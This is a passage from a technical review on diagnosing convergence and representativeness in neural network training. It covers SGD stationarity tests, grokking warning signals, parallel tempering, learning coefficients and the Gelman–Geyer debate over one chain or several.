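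A single weight with loss $\tfrac12aw^2$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$ shows where the negative sign comes from. If the weight is at the minimum, the first gradient is just noise, $\varepsilon_1$, and the step moves the weight to $-\eta\varepsilon_1$. The next gradient is $-a\eta\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, so the product of the two gradients is $-\eta as^2$ on average. Averaging over all the positions the weight visits in the stationary phase roughly halves this, to $-\tfrac12\eta as^2$.

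This signal is very weak. With $a=s=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the average product is about −0.005, while individual products have a standard deviation of about 1. The average would need around 160,000 steps to be two standard errors below zero, although the starting point stops affecting the run within a few hundred. Pesme and colleagues proved that, for quadratic losses in general, the test needs more than about $1/\eta^2$ steps, while settling takes only about $1/\eta$. With fewer steps, the sum after a cut in the learning rate is almost equally likely to be positive or negative. In their regression experiment, the test triggered so often that the learning rate soon fell almost to zero.

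The test can also pass a run that is diverging. Chee and Toulis note that if the learning rate is high enough to make SGD diverge, each step overshoots the minimum and the next gradient points back. The products are then negative, as they would be in a settled run.

Pesme and colleagues suggest tracking the distance between the current weights and the weights at the last change of learning rate. This distance grows during the transient phase and then levels off. When they tried this on a ResNet-18 image classifier, test accuracy stopped improving around epoch 50, but the distance kept growing until about epoch 150. Lowering the learning rate at epoch 50 gave a less accurate final network, while using the distance rule to lower it around epoch 140 matched the best hand-tuned schedule. This result comes from only one network.

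### Weights times gradient

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived a test that needs no assumption about the shape of the loss or the noise. One step of SGD changes the weights from $w$ to $w-\eta g$, where $g$ is the batch gradient. The squared length of the weight vector becomes

$$|w-\eta g|^2=|w|^2-2\eta\,w\cdot g+\eta^2|g|^2 .$$

In a stationary state, the average squared length is the same before and after the step, so the last two terms must cancel on average:

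$$\langle w\cdot g\rangle=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle |g|^2\rangle .$$

The program can calculate both sides during training with almost no extra computation. In the one-weight example with $\eta=0.01$, both sides are about 0.005 once the run has settled. But while the weight is still at 1, the left side averages 1 and the right side averages 0.01.

Yaida averaged each side of the equation over the second half of the run so far, much as MCMC users discard warmup samples. In two small image classifiers, the two sides converged within the first 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and took longer at lower rates. A scheduler that cut the learning rate by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1% reached about the same accuracy as a preset schedule.

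Yaida also warns that the relation is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. Adding up the first equation over $T$ steps shows why:

$$\overline{w\cdot g}-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\overline{|g|^2}=\frac{|w_0|^2-|w_T|^2}{2\eta T},$$

where the bars are averages over those steps. The gap between the two sides therefore depends only on how much the length of the weight vector changed between the first step and the last. A network whose weights travel a long way while keeping the same overall size will pass.

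Some runs have no stationary state. With a plain cross-entropy loss, a classifier that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes its answers more confident. Yaida added a penalty on large weights to prevent this.

### R-hat for an optimizer

*Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2020) borrows most directly from MCMC. Variational inference replaces a complicated posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a normal one, and uses an optimizer to adjust its parameters until it fits as closely as possible. The optimizer usually stops when the objective barely changes. Dhaka and colleagues instead treat its successive parameter values as a Markov chain. Every 100 steps, they compute split R-hat for each parameter over the last 100 values. Once the largest R-hat is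 below 1.1, they start averaging the parameter values, and they stop when the standard error of the average is small and the effective sample size is large enough.

On a small regression problem with housing data, the usual rule stopped after 2,100 steps and the new one after 5,900. After averaging, the error in the estimated means was 0.008 with the usual rule and 0.001 with the new one. A later paper, *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022), found that the R-hat rule detected stationarity better than SASA+, a competing test.

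However, a window of 100 steps is too short to reveal slow drift. Suppose a parameter jitters independently at each step and also drifts steadily. Split R-hat stays below 1.1 as long as the drift across the window is less than about 1.3 standard deviations of the jitter. Over 10,000 steps, the parameter could drift by about 130 standard deviations and still pass the check in every window.

A single run also can't reveal other solutions. Dhaka and colleagues fitted a small Bayesian neural network to 100 handwritten digits, a problem whose posterior has several modes. With four optimizer runs, the largest R-hat was 4.8. They point out that one run could not have shown this because both halves would come from the same mode.

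### Weights that keep moving

The theory behind most of these tests assumes a bowl in which every direction has noticeable curvature. Large networks have many directions that are almost flat. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five standard image classifiers that had already been trained on ImageNet and trained them for ten more epochs. Performance had converged, but the weights went on moving at a nearly constant speed. Their squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps,

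$$|w_k-w_0|^2\propto k^{c},$$

with no sign of levelling off. An ordinary random walk has $c=1$. In a ResNet-18, $c$ could be above or below 1 depending on the learning rate, batch size and momentum.

Networks can drift like this without heading toward a different solution. Kunin and colleagues derived a formula for the speed of the drift by assuming that the run had settled in a single bowl. After they fitted one unknown constant, the formula accurately predicted the speed at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. The distance can keep growing within a single bowl if the bowl is very wide in some directions. With their default settings for ResNet-18 (a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9), the influence of the starting point would take about a million steps to fade along a direction with curvature 0.001, and ten epochs of ImageNet provide only about 50,000.

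Such a run would therefore never pass a distance test, even if the network's behaviour had stopped changing. It would pass a test based on the loss at once, although it has covered little of its valley. The motion also includes oscillations. Kunin and colleagues think that these have too many unrelated frequencies in a large network for the path to close, whereas Chaudhari and Soatto had suggested that they form closed loops.

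### Cooling

The usual decay of the learning rate makes a single run harder still to judge. In a roughly quadratic valley, Yaida's relation implies that jitter keeps the average loss above its minimum by about

$$\tfrac14\,\eta\,\langle|g|^2\rangle .$$

The learning rate acts like a temperature. Lowering it during training resembles simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random moves at first and gradually smaller ones. A sampler keeps its settings fixed after warmup, but a decaying learning rate keeps changing, so the run's last checkpoints come from a process whose random moves are still shrinking.

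Lowering the learning rate makes a run look settled whether or not it is. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 90% of the excess loss from jitter, so the loss curve drops and then flattens. It also slows settling. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the influence of the starting point fades over about 1,000 steps of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, but over about a million at 0.0001. A training curve may therefore end flat only because the steps have become too small to change much.

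Yaida expects SGD at low learning rates to have several separate stationary distributions around different minima. Raising the learning rate merges these distributions, and lowering it splits them. After its learning rate is lowered, a run settles into one distribution and can pass every stationarity test there. Which one depends on the run's history, including how fast the rate fell.

A developer could resume training the finished network at a fixed learning rate and apply the tests to this additional training. This would show whether the run is stable near its final weights at that rate, but not whether lowering the learning rate more slowly, or using another seed, would have led to a different solution.

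### A plateau that ends

Grokking is the clearest example of a run that looks finished long before it is. The training loss falls to nearly zero, but test accuracy stays poor for a long time before rising sharply. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that in large-scale training, by contrast, test curves usually follow training curves closely. So grokking shows that a run can plateau before it has settled, but not how often this happens in large models.

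For their main task in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity. The training set contains 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. Every step uses the whole training set, so one epoch is one step. In their example run, training accuracy reached 100% at step 375. Test accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing, for thousands of steps and reached 95% only at about step 9,625.

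Someone who checked this run at step 5,000 would have found almost everything flat. Across this group of runs, the size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. Their distance from the initial weights had levelled off early in training. These quantities are closely related to the ones used by Yaida and by Pesme and colleagues, but their exact tests don't apply here because this network used a different optimizer and had no batch noise.

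| Measurement | Behaviour on the plateau | Warning before test performance improved |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% from step 375 | None |
| Size of the weights | Nearly constant; a lasting fall began around the time test loss improved | Little or none |
| Distance from the initial weights | Flat from early in training | None |
| Loss using only the part of the output that follows the correct rule | Near chance level | About 50 steps |
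| Response to short changes in weight decay | Orderly from about step 5,000 to 5,500 | About 4,000 steps, but measurable only afterwards |

The size of the weights gives more warning in some tasks. Lin and Wang saw it decline more clearly late in training in two other grokking tasks, including modular addition, in which the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock. But *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, reports that the size of the weights typically changes at or after the jump in test accuracy.

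### Measurements that give warning

Grokking looks sudden partly because accuracy counts an answer as wrong until the correct option becomes the most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while its accuracy remains zero. Recording probabilities as well as accuracy is easy, but it only helps if the probabilities change gradually.

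Researchers have also looked for progress measures, quantities inside the network that change while it is still forming the mechanism behind a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers usually find them by analysing the finished mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints. The fourth row of the table shows one. Calculating it required knowing the correct rule, which nobody would know when training a model on an open-ended task, and it still gave only about 50 steps of warning.

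The last row comes from an experiment that disturbs the run by changing its weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Lin and Wang restarted the run from 331 points on the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay by up to 5% for 500 steps, and then restored it. They recorded how much earlier or later each copy learned the rule. For copies that started before about step 5,000, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. For copies that started after about step 5,500, the more the weight decay was raised, the earlier they learned the rule, and the more it was lowered, the later they learned it.

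The group also measured loss barriers between the disturbed copies and the original, comparing the networks as they were when each first reached 95% test accuracy. Early disturbances often led to solutions separated from the original by a barrier, but later ones changed only the timing, and the barriers nearly vanished. The region of weight space where the run would end up therefore seems to have been determined while its test accuracy was still at chance.

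This is good evidence of hidden change, but nobody could have used it as a warning during the run. The response is a shift in when a copy generalizes, so measuring it requires training each copy until it generalizes. The experiment used 3,310 copies for this one run.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes something that a developer can measure during the run. The program takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the same starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If $w_{AB}$ and $w_{BA}$ are the two results, the "commutator defect" is

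$$\mathcal D=\frac{|w_{AB}-w_{BA}|}{|\eta g_A|\,|\eta g_B|} .$$

The order makes no difference where the loss surface has no curvature. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

One task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of the 12 runs that grokked on it, 11 set off the alarm beforehand. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the alarm came between steps 700 and 1,700 for three seeds, and test accuracy reached 98% between steps 6,500 and 7,200. At the lowest learning rate, the alarm came at step 3,000 and generalization at step 115,000.

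The alarm does little to predict when a run will generalize. On a second task, tracking the depth of nested brackets, it came at step 200 for all three seeds at a learning rate of 0.001, but the runs grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu reports that the lead time grows slightly faster than the total time to grokking, following a power law that fits very well on the first task. Much of that fit is built into the definition of lead time, which is the total time minus the alarm time. Because the alarm usually comes early, the lead time is usually close to the total time.

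The defect may also respond to memorization. For small steps, its numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and its denominator to the square of that size, so the defect rises as the gradients shrink. If the training loss falls towards zero and the gradients become ten times smaller, the defect becomes about ten times larger even if the curvature stays the same. In earlier arithmetic experiments cited by Xu, the measure of curvature also grew 30 to 50 times in networks that never grokked. Xu's interventions are stronger evidence that the geometry matters, because suppressing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task.

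A useful alarm also must not go off in runs that will not generalize. Xu's experiments hardly test this, because 27 of the 29 runs on the two new tasks grokked. Other training recipes succeed much less often. Only 177 of the 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang trained on the even-or-odd task finished their 10,000 steps with at least 95% test accuracy. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks on modular addition, and 168 grokked. With recipes like these, an alarm that went off in every run that had memorized its training data would usually be wrong.

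## Measuring how much weight a solution deserves

Repeated runs and parallel chains can find several solutions without showing how much of the posterior each one holds. Counting the chains stuck in each mode doesn't help, because the count only reflects where the chains started. Estimating a mode's mass requires either a sampler that moves between modes or a measurement of each mode's volume in weight space.

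### Why gradients hide the proportions

Many samplers and diagnostics use only the score, the gradient of the log density, because it doesn't depend on the unknown normalizing constant. But the score also gives no information about the relative size of a well-separated mode. Doubling the density throughout one mode adds the same constant to the log density everywhere in that mode, so the gradient stays the same.

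Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, worked this out for two humps at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, that hold shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the probability. The score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{x}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\pi_1-\pi_2\,e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}}{\pi_1+\pi_2\,e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}}.$$

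The exponential is practically zero to the left of the centre, so the last fraction is practically 1 and the shares cancel. The shares affect the score only in the gap between the humps, where there are almost no draws.

The Fisher divergence, a common way to compare two distributions by their scores, is half the average squared difference between those scores. In one of their examples, the divergence between a 50/50 mixture and a mixture with shares of 0.1% and 99.9% was below one millionth. A sample drawn entirely from the 0.1% component had a divergence of only 1.6 millionths, although it missed nearly the whole target. Stein discrepancies, which check a set of draws against a target density, have the same weakness. Draws that were 10% A and 90% B would therefore pass such a check against the invented recipe's posterior, which is 95% A and 5% B.

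*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching higher derivatives does not help. Adding noise can help, because it blurs the humps until they overlap. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026), the score of the blurred mixture is an average of the two humps' scores, weighted by the probability that a point came from each hump. Where the humps overlap, those probabilities depend on the shares. Wenliang and Kanagawa similarly added noise to the draws and flattened the target to match. This made their check more sensitive, but it still did not reliably identify the correct shares.

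### Heating the target

Parallel tempering, which Geyer introduced in 1991, flattens the target so that a sampler can cross between modes. It runs several chains at once, each on a version $\pi(x)^\beta$ of the target, with $\beta$ ranging from 1 for the real target down to nearly 0 for the hottest chain. In the two-hump example with $\sigma = 0.1$, setting $\beta = 0.02$ raises the density in the middle, relative to the peak, from $4\times10^{-22}$ to about 0.37, so a chain crosses easily.

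Neighbouring chains regularly propose to swap their current points. If chains $i$ and $j$ are at $x_i$ and $x_j$, they swap with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\pi(x_j)}{\pi(x_i)}\right)^{\beta_i-\beta_j}\right\}.$$

A point that crossed the region between modes in a hot chain can therefore move down to the chain that samples the real target. The acceptance rule keeps every chain's long-run distribution correct, including the share of probability in each mode.

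*Parallel Tempering on Optimized Paths* (2021) defines a round trip as a new point travelling from the hottest level to the target and back. After each round trip, the target chain's mode is nearly independent of its previous one, so the number of trips is roughly the number of independent draws available for estimating the shares. With 100 trips, an estimate of B's 5% share would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The estimated shares still depend on where the chains started if there have been no round trips.

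*Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (2019) gives a benchmark for the count. The scheme alternates between two sets of neighbouring pairs, so that points tend to keep moving in one direction instead of wandering up and down. With many levels, the best possible rate is

$$\frac{1}{2+2\Lambda}$$

round trips per round of swaps, where $\Lambda$ is approximately the sum of the rejection rates between neighbouring levels. If $\Lambda = 9$, the chains could complete at best one trip every 20 rounds, and one trip every 2,000 rounds would point to a problem. *Quantifying the Speed-Up from Non-Reversibility in MCMC Tempering Algorithms* (2025) tested related predictions about the effect of temperature spacing on a 100-dimensional target, with 20 billion iterations for each of 20 spacings. The simulated round-trip rates agreed closely with the theory.

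Swapping chains is much harder with neural networks because a swap depends on the difference between two total losses, and small batches give only a noisy estimate of this difference. According to *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023), correcting for this noise severely reduces the acceptance rate on large datasets. *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation* (2022) gives each pair of chains a window of several attempts to swap. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 attempts in a window fail is only 12%, but every stage of a round trip takes longer.

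A high round-trip count also doesn't guarantee that the chains found every mode. It measures movement between temperatures, so a chain could make many round trips without entering a narrow mode.

### Weighting stuck chains by their predictions

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, doubt that tempering will work in large models. Tempering needs careful tuning, its theoretical speed drops quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and raising the temperature does not widen the narrow passages that cause entropic barriers. They instead leave the chains stuck and choose a weight for each one.

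They start many chains from scattered points and use split R-hat to check that each chain has settled within its own region. For each data point $y_i$, they then estimate the probability $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ that chain $k$ would have given it if the chain had been fitted to the other data. An importance-sampling formula supplies these estimates without refitting. Finally, they choose chain weights $w_k$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to maximize

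$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

They add chains until this score stops improving. Unlike simple pooling, the method doesn't give a mode more weight just because more chains reach it. If eight chains reach B and two reach A, the best total weight for each solution is about the same as if one chain had reached each.

The paper stresses that stacking weights are not estimates of posterior mass. In one example, half of the data come from a heavy-tailed distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, but the model assumes a single centre. With 100 data points, one mode held nearly all of the posterior mass because it fitted that sample slightly better. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52, which predicts new data much better because the data come from both centres.

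If two modes make identical predictions, every division of weight between them gets the same stacking score, even if one has a thousand times the mass of the other. The paper uses a mild prior on the stacking weights to settle such ties. Stacking is therefore well suited to combining networks for prediction, but its weights don't show how typical any network is of the posterior or of training.

### Turning room into probability

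A mode's mass depends on its height and its volume. For a smooth bowl, both are easy to calculate. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, approximate the posterior by placing a bell curve on each minimum $k$, with mass proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-nL_k}}{\sqrt{\det H_k}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_k$ is the average loss at the minimum (with the prior included) and $H_k$ is the matrix of curvatures. In one of their examples, two equally curved minima differ in average loss by $4/n$. As $n$ grows, the minima's shares of the mass approach 98% and 2%. If the gap shrinks more slowly, as $4/\sqrt n$, the worse minimum's share approaches zero.

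This formula fails for neural networks because they have flat directions, in which the curvature is zero. The determinant is then zero and the predicted mass is infinite. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces curvature with the rate at which volume shrinks. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at the solution. In the simplest case,

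$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two losses. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$ the coefficient is 1, so halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area. For $w_1^2w_2^4$ it is 1/4, so halving $\varepsilon$ removes only 16% of the area. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has a coefficient of $d/2$, and flat directions lower it.

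The negative logarithm of a region's unnormalized posterior mass is its free energy, which for large $n$ is approximately

$$F \approx nL+\lambda\log n .$$

The mass ratio of two solutions is therefore about

$$\frac{\text{mass of A}}{\text{mass of B}}\approx e^{\,n(L_B-L_A)}\;n^{\,\lambda_B-\lambda_A}.$$

Suppose A and B have equal loss, $n$ is 1,000,000 and A's coefficient is lower by 2. A then has $10^{12}$ times the mass of B. The two would have equal mass if B's loss were lower than A's by $2\log(10^6)/10^6$, or about 0.000028 per example. In the invented recipe, which has 10,000 examples, A's total loss is 3 nats lower than B's, and the two would have equal mass if B's coefficient were lower than A's by 0.33.

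These ratios are only leading-order estimates. The full volume formula can include powers of $-\log\varepsilon$, and each extra power multiplies the mass by about 14 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The estimates also omit constant factors, which can be enormous. A bowl that is twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions has $10^{30}$ times the volume, even though both have a coefficient of 50. A lower coefficient guarantees more mass only with enough data, which may be far more than the network trained on.

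### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when a sampler jostles the trained weights $w^*$:

1. Record the average training loss $L_n(w^*)$.
2. Set $\beta = 1/\log n$, which heats the posterior, and add a spring of strength $\gamma$ that pulls the sampler back towards $w^*$. The distribution to sample is

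$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2\right\}.$$

3. Run SGLD from $w^*$. With step size $\epsilon$ and the gradient $g$ of the average loss on a small batch, each step is

$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(-n\beta\,g+\gamma(w^*-w)\big)+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon).$$

4. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the other $T$ steps, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_n(w_t)-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

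A single weight with loss $\tfrac12aw^2$ shows why this works. Without the spring, the heated distribution has variance $1/(n\beta a)$, so the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ above its minimum. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, which is the correct value for any curvature $a$.

The same example shows how the step size biases the estimate. With finite steps and exact gradients, the sampler settles at

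$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1/2}{1-\epsilon n\beta a/4}.$$

The estimate is 0.67 when $\epsilon n\beta a = 1$ and 1 when the product is 2, and the sampler diverges when the product reaches 4. A real network has both steep and flat directions. With a step small enough for the steep ones, the sampler may hardly explore the flat ones in the time available, which makes the estimate too low.

Estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. This happens when $w^*$ is not at a minimum, as is common partway through training, because the sampler moves downhill to lower losses than where it started. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that on a pure slope with gradient $g$, the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2|g|^2/\gamma$, which depends on the spring and the slope and contains no information about volume.

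Small errors in the starting loss can greatly change $\hat\lambda$. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the multiplier $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.000028 in the starting loss changes $\hat\lambda$ by 2, which corresponds to a factor of $10^{12}$ in mass.

### Tests against known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* why there is no general proof that SGLD converges here. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the centre. In a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2M$ for $M$ layers. With two layers, the gradient already grows as the cube of the distance, and earlier results show that simple Langevin samplers can diverge in such cases.

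Deep linear networks are useful for testing because their exact coefficients are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated random networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights and compared five samplers over a range of step sizes. Every sampler seemed to be right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by coefficient.

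The version based on the RMSProp optimizer also made it easier to notice when the step size was too large. The loss spiked and the estimates rose far above the theoretical maximum of $d/2$, so a user could see the problem without knowing the right answer. The other version, based on Adam, got worse gradually, with no obvious warning.

The benchmark shows that local sampling can work in very large models, but its task is easier than the real one. Each chain started at weights that generated the data exactly, whereas a trained network may not have reached a minimum of the loss. Linear networks may also lack some kinds of flatness found in practical networks.

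For non-linear models, exact learning coefficients have mostly been limited to special cases. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give the first algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for a broad class of two-parameter models. They applied it to tiny networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient. These models provide new, though very small, test cases for samplers.

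Cai's paper corrects for noise in the loss measurements. It uses an alternative estimator, $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the loss along the sampler's path, which needs no starting loss and can't be negative. But losses measured on small batches vary even when the weights don't change, which inflates the variance. Cai evaluates each set of weights on several fresh batches, estimates the noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it from the variance.

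The correction was large because noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 in small networks learning handwritten digits. The raw variance kept falling between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, while the corrected variance dipped and then rose. Without the correction, a user would have missed the turning point. The correction does not fix errors in the sampler's own movements, and a slope still distorts the result, now by making it too large.

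### Does training favour the roomier solution?

Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led a ResNet-18 to solutions with lower estimated local learning coefficients and better test accuracy, even though training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs. These settings therefore affect how much low-loss volume surrounds the solution, although they do not appear in the posterior.

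*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher learning coefficient to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. The paper derives formulas for two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime $p$, with hidden units that square their inputs. In the typical case, each distinct hidden unit adds $(3p-1)/2$ to the coefficient, or 79 for $p = 53$, so a solution that uses fewer distinct units has far more nearby parameter settings that fit almost as well. In the paper's experiments, coefficients estimated from the training data tracked the start of generalization.

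The account explains which solution has the most posterior weight but not how long the network takes to reach it. The dataset stays the same throughout training, so that solution has the most weight from the first step. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimizer.

Wang and Murfet (2026) ran a more direct test in *Patterning*. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. The Nested rule checks the order of the brackets, while the Equal-Count rule only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data contained no sequences that distinguish the two rules, such as "))((". They then looked for training examples that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than the other, added similar examples to the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

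| Training data | Effect on the coefficients | Mean accuracy on distinguishing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" examples added | Higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" examples added | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

High accuracy means a network learned Nested. Both shifts went in the direction predicted from the coefficients, although the second set of examples was meant to raise Equal-Count's coefficient. This is good evidence that changes in volume can predict changes in what training finds. It is not conclusive, because the new examples also changed the gradients throughout training and could have made one rule easier to learn for other reasons.

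The sizes of the shifts are harder to explain. If an accuracy of 0.310 means that about 31% of the original networks learned Nested, the two coefficients in the mass ratio formula would have to be almost equal. With 100,000 training examples, for instance, they could differ by only about 0.07, since a difference of 1 would make one rule 100,000 times as probable as the other. The mixture of outcomes therefore probably depends heavily on the starting weights and other details of training. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

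### Drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks. They consider the region around a trained network in which the outputs stay within an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats of the trained network's outputs, and estimate the probability that random initial weights would land there. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, that probability was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

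To get this figure, they pick random directions from the trained weights and search along each one for the distance $r$ at which the outputs have changed too much. In $N$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$. Because $N$ is so large, the directions with the largest $r$ dominate the average. With 31 million weights, a direction whose $r$ is 1% larger than another's contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. A few thousand random directions will almost certainly miss the ones with the largest $r$, so the estimate comes out far too small.

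Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using records kept by the Adam optimizer to choose flatter directions more often, and they correct the average for that choice. Since a large overestimate is very unlikely, they treat larger estimates as more accurate. They still do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, so a comparison between two networks could be wrong if the method underestimates one volume much more than the other.

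Their comparison of normal networks with "poisoned" ones, trained to fail on held-out data, did come out as expected. In an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, the poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

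The probability that training produces a network depends on how many starting points lead to it, so it can differ from the random-draw probability. In the invented recipe, for example, solutions A and B have equal volumes but very different frequencies. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, which would make volume a good guide to frequency, but they say this needs more research.

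They also suggest measuring the set of starting weights that leads to a given behaviour, which would correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces it. Until someone does this, a large gap in volume is a reason to expect the larger-volume solution more often, but it can't be converted into a percentage of runs. For common outcomes, it is simpler to count trained networks, as Mingard and colleagues did. With 100 runs, a 30% share could be estimated to within about 9 percentage points. Volume estimates are more useful for solutions too rare to appear in any practical number of runs, if someone can construct an example to measure.

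## When runs agree and are still unrepresentative

Researchers can compare two solutions only after finding both. If every run of a recipe ends in the same kind of network, the runs don't show whether a different solution exists. Statisticians have the same problem with false convergence, which Geyer calls pseudo-convergence, and have disagreed since the early 1990s about how to guard against it.

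### One long chain or several

Two consecutive papers in the journal *Statistical Science* gave opposing advice. *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (Gelman and Rubin, 1992) recommended running several chains from widely scattered starting points and comparing them. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) recommended using all the computation for one long chain.

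In *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, Gelman and Rubin (1992) use an example to argue for running several chains. They simulated the Ising model, a simplified magnet, on a 100-by-100 grid where each site points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. They tracked the correlation between neighbouring sites, which in theory is nearly 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

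One chain started from a random grid. Over its first 500 steps, it seemed to settle by about step 300, but the next 1,500 steps showed that it had not. By step 2,000 it looked settled again. A second chain, started from a grid in which all neighbours matched, also looked settled, but at a higher correlation. Neither chain alone showed the problem, which arose even though the correlation's distribution has only one peak.

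The choice of starting points mattered as much as the number of chains. In a random grid of this size, the correlation between neighbours is zero, give or take about 0.007. Two random grids differ at about half their sites but are practically identical in the quantity Gelman and Rubin tracked. The orderly starting grid exposed the problem, since ten chains started from random grids would probably have climbed together and agreed.

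Geyer did not trust agreement between chains, and he showed why with a distribution shaped like a witch's hat, with a wide flat brim and a narrow peak. The sampler in his example changes one coordinate at a time, so it can jump from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates are already in the right range. With ten coordinates and a peak that covers a tenth of the range of each, the other nine are all in range about once in a billion attempts. Many short chains with scattered starting points would miss the peak and agree on a wrong answer.

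One long chain is no better at finding such a peak than many short ones with the same total number of steps, because both make the same number of attempts. But once the long chain finds the peak, it has time to move back and forth between peak and brim, so its samples can reflect their proportions. In his later handbook chapter, Geyer mentions samplers that seemed to be converging until, after weeks of running, they reached a new region and the results changed radically. He also points out that the theorems accompanying many diagnostics prove that a converged chain will probably pass, but not that a chain that only appears to have converged will probably fail.

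For neural networks, starting runs from scattered points is more practical than training them for longer, because lengthening a run changes the training recipe. But standard practice doesn't provide scattered starting points.

### Random weights start in similar places

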